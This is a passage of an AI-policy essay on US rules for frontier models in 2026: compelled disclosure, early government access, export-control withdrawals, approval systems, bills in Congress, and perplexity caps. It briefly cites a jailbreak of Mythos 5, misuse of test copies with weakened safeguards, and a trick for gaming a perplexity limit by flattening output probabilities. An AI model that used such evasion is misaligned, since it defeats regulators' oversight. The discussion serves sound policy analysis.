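Confidential filing removes most of the trade-secret problem, because competitors never see the information. Oregon combines confidential filing with publication in its rules on drug prices. When the price of an expensive drug rises by 10% or more in a year, the manufacturer must report its costs, profits and reasons for the increase. The state publishes the report but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires their release. By December 2023, manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, and the state had published none of them.

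The Ninth Circuit upheld the reporting duty in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). The court also rejected the industry's argument that every release of a trade secret in the public interest would be a taking. The effect of a release would depend on the secret and how much of it the state revealed.

Confidentiality offers less certain protection against compelled-speech claims. Judge Lucy Koh, who wrote the Oregon opinion, would treat a required report to a government agency more leniently than a required message to the public, unless the company has to make a political or ideological statement. She pointed out that two other appeals courts had rejected compelled-speech claims about reports to the tax authorities and the Securities and Exchange Commission. But she did not decide whether *X Corp.* rules out this approach, because Oregon also won under the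 stricter one. The Ninth Circuit had already applied strict scrutiny to a confidential report in *NetChoice*.

Keeping a report confidential may even weaken a state's case for requiring it. Oregon's reports counted as commercial speech partly because they informed people who buy medicines, and the emissions figures counted partly because they informed investors. A report that only the government can read informs neither group, so it might face a stricter test than a public one if judges insist on a link to a sale or an investment. Confidentiality would not matter under Koh's approach, which is a good reason for courts to adopt it.

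### Applying the rulings to Heron

None of these rulings decides what a state can make an AI company say about safety, so the following is analysis rather than settled law.

A duty to state Heron's training computation is the safest of the three sample duties. The company would report a number about its own work, much like an emissions figure, without giving an opinion. If the state publishes the number, the company might claim a trade secret, since an exact figure can help rivals estimate how efficiently it trains models. The state could avoid most of this problem by publishing only a range, such as "above 10^26 FLOP", and keeping the exact figure confidential.

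Requiring the company to describe Heron's internal use to a regulator is somewhat riskier legally. How many engineers use the model, what they let it do and which safeguards they have removed are all facts, and confidential filing protects the company's secrets. But if Heron is not for sale, the company can argue that the report has nothing to do with a commercial transaction. The risk also grows if the regulator asks for the company's opinion on how dangerous the internal use is. California's confidential summaries summarise assessments of catastrophic risk, so they are more open to challenge than a plain list of facts.

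The duty to publish a risk assessment is the most vulnerable to challenge. It shares several features with the climate reports, because the company must make predictions, use the state's own definition of a catastrophic risk and publish the result. California would still have good arguments for it. The assessment concerns the company's own model, and the company can choose its methods. Whether Heron can help someone make a pathogen is a technical question, even if the answer is uncertain. Preventing mass deaths is also a stronger interest than informing investors, though California would have to show that no less restrictive rule would work.

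A lawmaker could lower the legal risk by asking for measured results, which Guha and colleagues prefer for practical reasons. A test score is easier to defend in court because it is a fact about the company's own work, while a statement that the remaining risk is acceptable is a judgement. The state would lose the company's explanation of why it thought the release was safe, unless it could ask for that in private.

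### The argument from interstate commerce

Companies can also object that a state may not regulate how they build AI. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have inferred that states may not unduly burden that commerce, even when Congress has not legislated. In a16z's *Who Regulates AI?*, Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, compares AI models to cars, arguing that California may set its own speed limits but would cause chaos across the country if it redesigned the engine. A company trains the same model for use in every state, so a Californian rule on training would also affect users in Texas. Frazier adds that some state legislators openly claim to be acting for the whole nation because Congress has not acted.

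The main legal reply is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let stand California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. Farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat, but the Court refused to treat a state law as invalid just because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere. This doctrine is mainly meant to prevent protectionism, when a state favours its own businesses over outsiders. It would be hard to accuse SB 53 of that, since several of the companies it covers are based in California.

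A challenger can still argue that a law's burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits. The business groups in the climate case also made a commerce claim, but the November ruling dealt only with speech. Congress could settle the matter by overriding state laws. Trahan's office said the June 2026 draft bill would have overridden AB 2013, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

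Frazier's comparison fits some AI laws better than others. Complying with SB 1047's shutdown requirement would have been rather like redesigning an engine. But a company that must report its training computation can keep training as before and send the same figure to every state.

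## Stronger controls tried or proposed in 2026

A company can file every report the law requires and still release a dangerous model. In June 2026 the US government tried to control releases more directly. It asked AI companies for early access to their most capable models, and ten days later it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that customers were already using.

### Thirty days of government access

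The request for early access grew out of Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. It was to work in steps:

1. The developer asks whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a secret test of hacking ability.
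2. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

If Heron's maker wanted banks and hospitals to have the model on 1 September, officials could start testing it on 2 August. General release would come later, and the order sets no date for it. The test also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the framework.

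The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or clearance. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, found no penalties for companies that stay out of the framework, but thought they might find it harder to win government contracts or be chosen as trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework will have gaps if major developers decline to join, that the order provides no new money, and that a government store of sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

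Early access lets officials run their own tests, which no transparency report allows. Thirty days is also ten times as long as Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra. But the developer has to come forward first, with a model that only its own staff may know about, and it chooses which version to submit. The framework therefore depends on voluntary disclosure at the start.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

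On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company said it could comply only by switching off both models for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

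Export controls have long been used to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. Here they took effect quickly and also applied inside the company, which a rule on release alone would not have done. But they restrict access by nationality, and an American criminal could have misused the models just as easily. The order cut off everyone's access only because Anthropic had no quick way to separate its customers by nationality. It also worked only because Anthropic had not published the weights.

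According to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026), the government acted after Amazon sent it a report on a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that gave access to Mythos 5. If that is right, the information that prompted the year's strongest intervention came from another company, and no disclosure law had required it. One alarming fact is enough for the government to use an emergency power of this kind, but someone has to notice the fact and report it. Nobody outside Anthropic could have found a jailbreak in a model that the company used only internally.

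Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government has not published the order. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how serious the jailbreak was, or what changed in the 18 days before the department lifted the controls. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over the military use of its models, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the withdrawal partly continued that fight. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is also very critical of the administration, but accepts that the withdrawal may have been legitimate.

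### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to all customers on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Adam Conner's Center for American Progress article argues that no single step created a licensing system, but that the steps together did. The government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. OpenAI agreed to wait, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), published in Lawfare in October, makes the same charge. Conner's employer leans left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation,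 had already described the June order as an involuntary approval system in practice.

The description fits GPT-5.6 well, since OpenAI held back the full release until the government agreed, but it fits the withdrawal of Anthropic's two products less well. A licensing system normally lets a company apply, learn the standard and get an answer before it sells anything, and Anthropic's products were already on the market.

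Congress has not authorised a licensing system, and Just Security argued that the courts would quickly stop a compulsory one that had no basis in statute. A request avoids that problem because, if the company agrees, there is no order for a judge to review. The lack of an order also makes the arrangement hard to challenge if officials misuse it. Conner imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, as a trusted partner before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but under secret rules outsiders would not know if it had.

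Very little about the framework is public. An official said in early August that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the White House had not released it by 10 September. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Conner's open questions include which models it covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether a company that takes part may still share its models with foreign governments. A company can learn its obligations under California's SB 53 by reading the law, but it may have to ask what taking part in the federal framework requires.

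RANE (2026) warned that limits on release and export could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. The twelve days of limited access to GPT-5.6 probably did little such harm, but developers cannot plan around a delay of unknown length.

The government's approval of GPT-5.6 did not prevent harm from the model either. The attack on Hugging Face began three days after Axios reported the approval, and it involved test copies of GPT-5.6 Sol with weakened safeguards. If officials had examined only the version for sale, they would have learned little about the risk from those copies.

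### Approval from training to release

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) describes a possible approval system that is complete and open. The system would apply only to the largest AI projects, and a company would need permission before a large training run and again before deployment.

Heron might have to apply for approval before pre-training, stating how much computation it will use, how it will protect the weights and which abilities it expects the model to gain. The regulator would allow the run, refuse it or set conditions. After training, specialists would test the model, and Heron could release it only if the regulator was satisfied. Heron would have to keep sending in reports after release, and the regulator could withdraw its approval.

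Salvador identifies five main difficulties. Companies may deploy a model without permission. Nobody has settled what a model must show to be ready for release, and experiments on models are not yet reliable. The regulator also has to filter out safe models before they enter the process, and keep the burden of the process down.

Some invented figures give a sense of that burden. Suppose each review takes a month and delays the company by a month. If Heron's 10,000 chips stand idle before training, at a rental price of $2 an hour each, the first review costs:

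10,000 × 720 hours × $2 = $14.4 million

Delaying the release costs another $50 million in lost sales, the figure used earlier for Heron. The total of about $64 million is worth paying if the two reviews reduce the chance of a $500 billion catastrophe by more than about 1 in 7,800. The company could avoid most of the other $14 million or so by applying early or using the chips for other work. A delay would cost far more for a model with larger sales, and the total leaves out the benefits customers lose while they wait.

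The regulator would need a manageable number of staff. Five developers that each submitted four models a year would need 40 reviews, two per model. If each review took ten specialists a month, the regulator would need about 33 of them full time, far fewer than the 232 inspectors in Shavit's worldwide scheme. Hiring them would be harder, because the companies they would be judging want the same people.

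Under one proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, would run a release requirement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that this requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute adds that, with roughly five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors.

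An approval system needs more information than a disclosure law, and needs it earlier. Before training, there is no model to test, so the regulator has to decide from the company's forecasts and past record. Before release, the regulator needs the model itself, including the helpful-only version. Companies have a stronger reason to answer than under a plain reporting duty, because they cannot go ahead until they do. This helps only with companies that apply, so a secret training run would escape both reviews.

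### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for frontier AI that Congress had by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in when they act and who tests the models.

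| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Main approach | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Tests before internal use or release, and limits on development |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |

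The FRONTIER Act is closest to disclosure. The version that Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July set duties that depended on the developer's size, including model cards, risk-management frameworks, audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance. Even then, the bill went beyond reporting by including a power to suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. That version would also have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure. A regulator that can suspend a model but has no fixed safety standard must justify each order with evidence about that model, so its orders can be only as well founded as the reports and audits it receives.

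Schiff's MONITOR Act would write licensing into law by barring companies from releasing an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues see this as a formal version of what the administration already does. With a statute, companies could at least read the rules, and courts could apply them. But approval before release would not cover a model like Heron that stays inside the company for eight months. For models that do reach the market, the regulator would rely on reports from independent testers, who need enough time and access to the right versions.

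The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest in regulating development. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against other people. Hugging Face would presumably have had a claim under that liability rule.

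An evaluator inside OpenAI could also have seen the alarm of 27 June, but might not have understood its importance any better than the staff did. This bill depends least of the three on what companies choose to write down, because evaluators could inspect the models and records directly. They would still have to know that a checkpoint existed before they could ask to test it, and OpenAI itself lost track of one during its shutdown in July.

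The bill's main weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated that efficiency grows sixfold each year. At that rate, developers would by July 2028 need about a fifteenth of the computation to reach today's abilities.

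None of these proposals is law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats will control. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a formal Republican backer, although Trahan is still talking to Obernolte. The White House continues to act without a new statute. Hashim and colleagues report that a body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

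### Limiting how fast models improve

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI make companies state and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could require meaningful human oversight too, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill is the first to deal directly with "pacing", which means deliberately limiting how quickly AI improves.

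AI companies had raised the idea themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on pacing in September. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far models may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity as the measure.

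Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Its perplexity is:

(2 × 4 × 8 × 4)^(1/4) = 256^(1/4) = 4

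The model had a perplexity of 4, meaning its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Because lower perplexity is better, a legal limit would set a minimum perplexity. If the minimum were 3, a company could build the first model but not the second.

The measure has advantages for a lawmaker. It takes little computation, and a company can apply it to any checkpoint, including one that has not yet learned to refuse requests. The result is a number from a fixed formula, so it is less open to dispute than the result of a test of whether a model schemes.

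Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but he objects to basing limits on perplexity. He argues that it misses much of what makes models capable. A model may learn through reinforcement learning to break into networks without getting better at predicting ordinary text, and a perplexity floor would not detect the change.

He also thinks the measure is easy to game. Suppose each correct token was the first choice of the model with a perplexity of 2. The company could add a final step that spreads the probabilities more evenly, so that each correct token gets 1/4 and still comes first. Perplexity would rise to 4, which is legal, but a user who always takes the model's first choice would get the same answers as before. An inspector could catch this trick by examining the final step, but then the test would no longer rely only on a number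 the company reports.

Finally, Kaplan objects that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, since they could keep improving their models that way without crossing the floor. That would be a perverse result if Cohen and colleagues are right, because they worry most about agents trained to pursue reward over long periods. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but each of these objections depends on how models behave, so other companies could check them against their own records.

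To enforce a perplexity limit, a regulator would need access to the model so it could test every important checkpoint on text the model has never seen. It would also need to know that no better model existed on another server, which requires the kind of inspection that Shavit and others have designed but no government has put in place. CAISI could instead limit inputs such as computation, which inspectors can measure more easily, but it would have to keep tightening the limit as training became more efficient.
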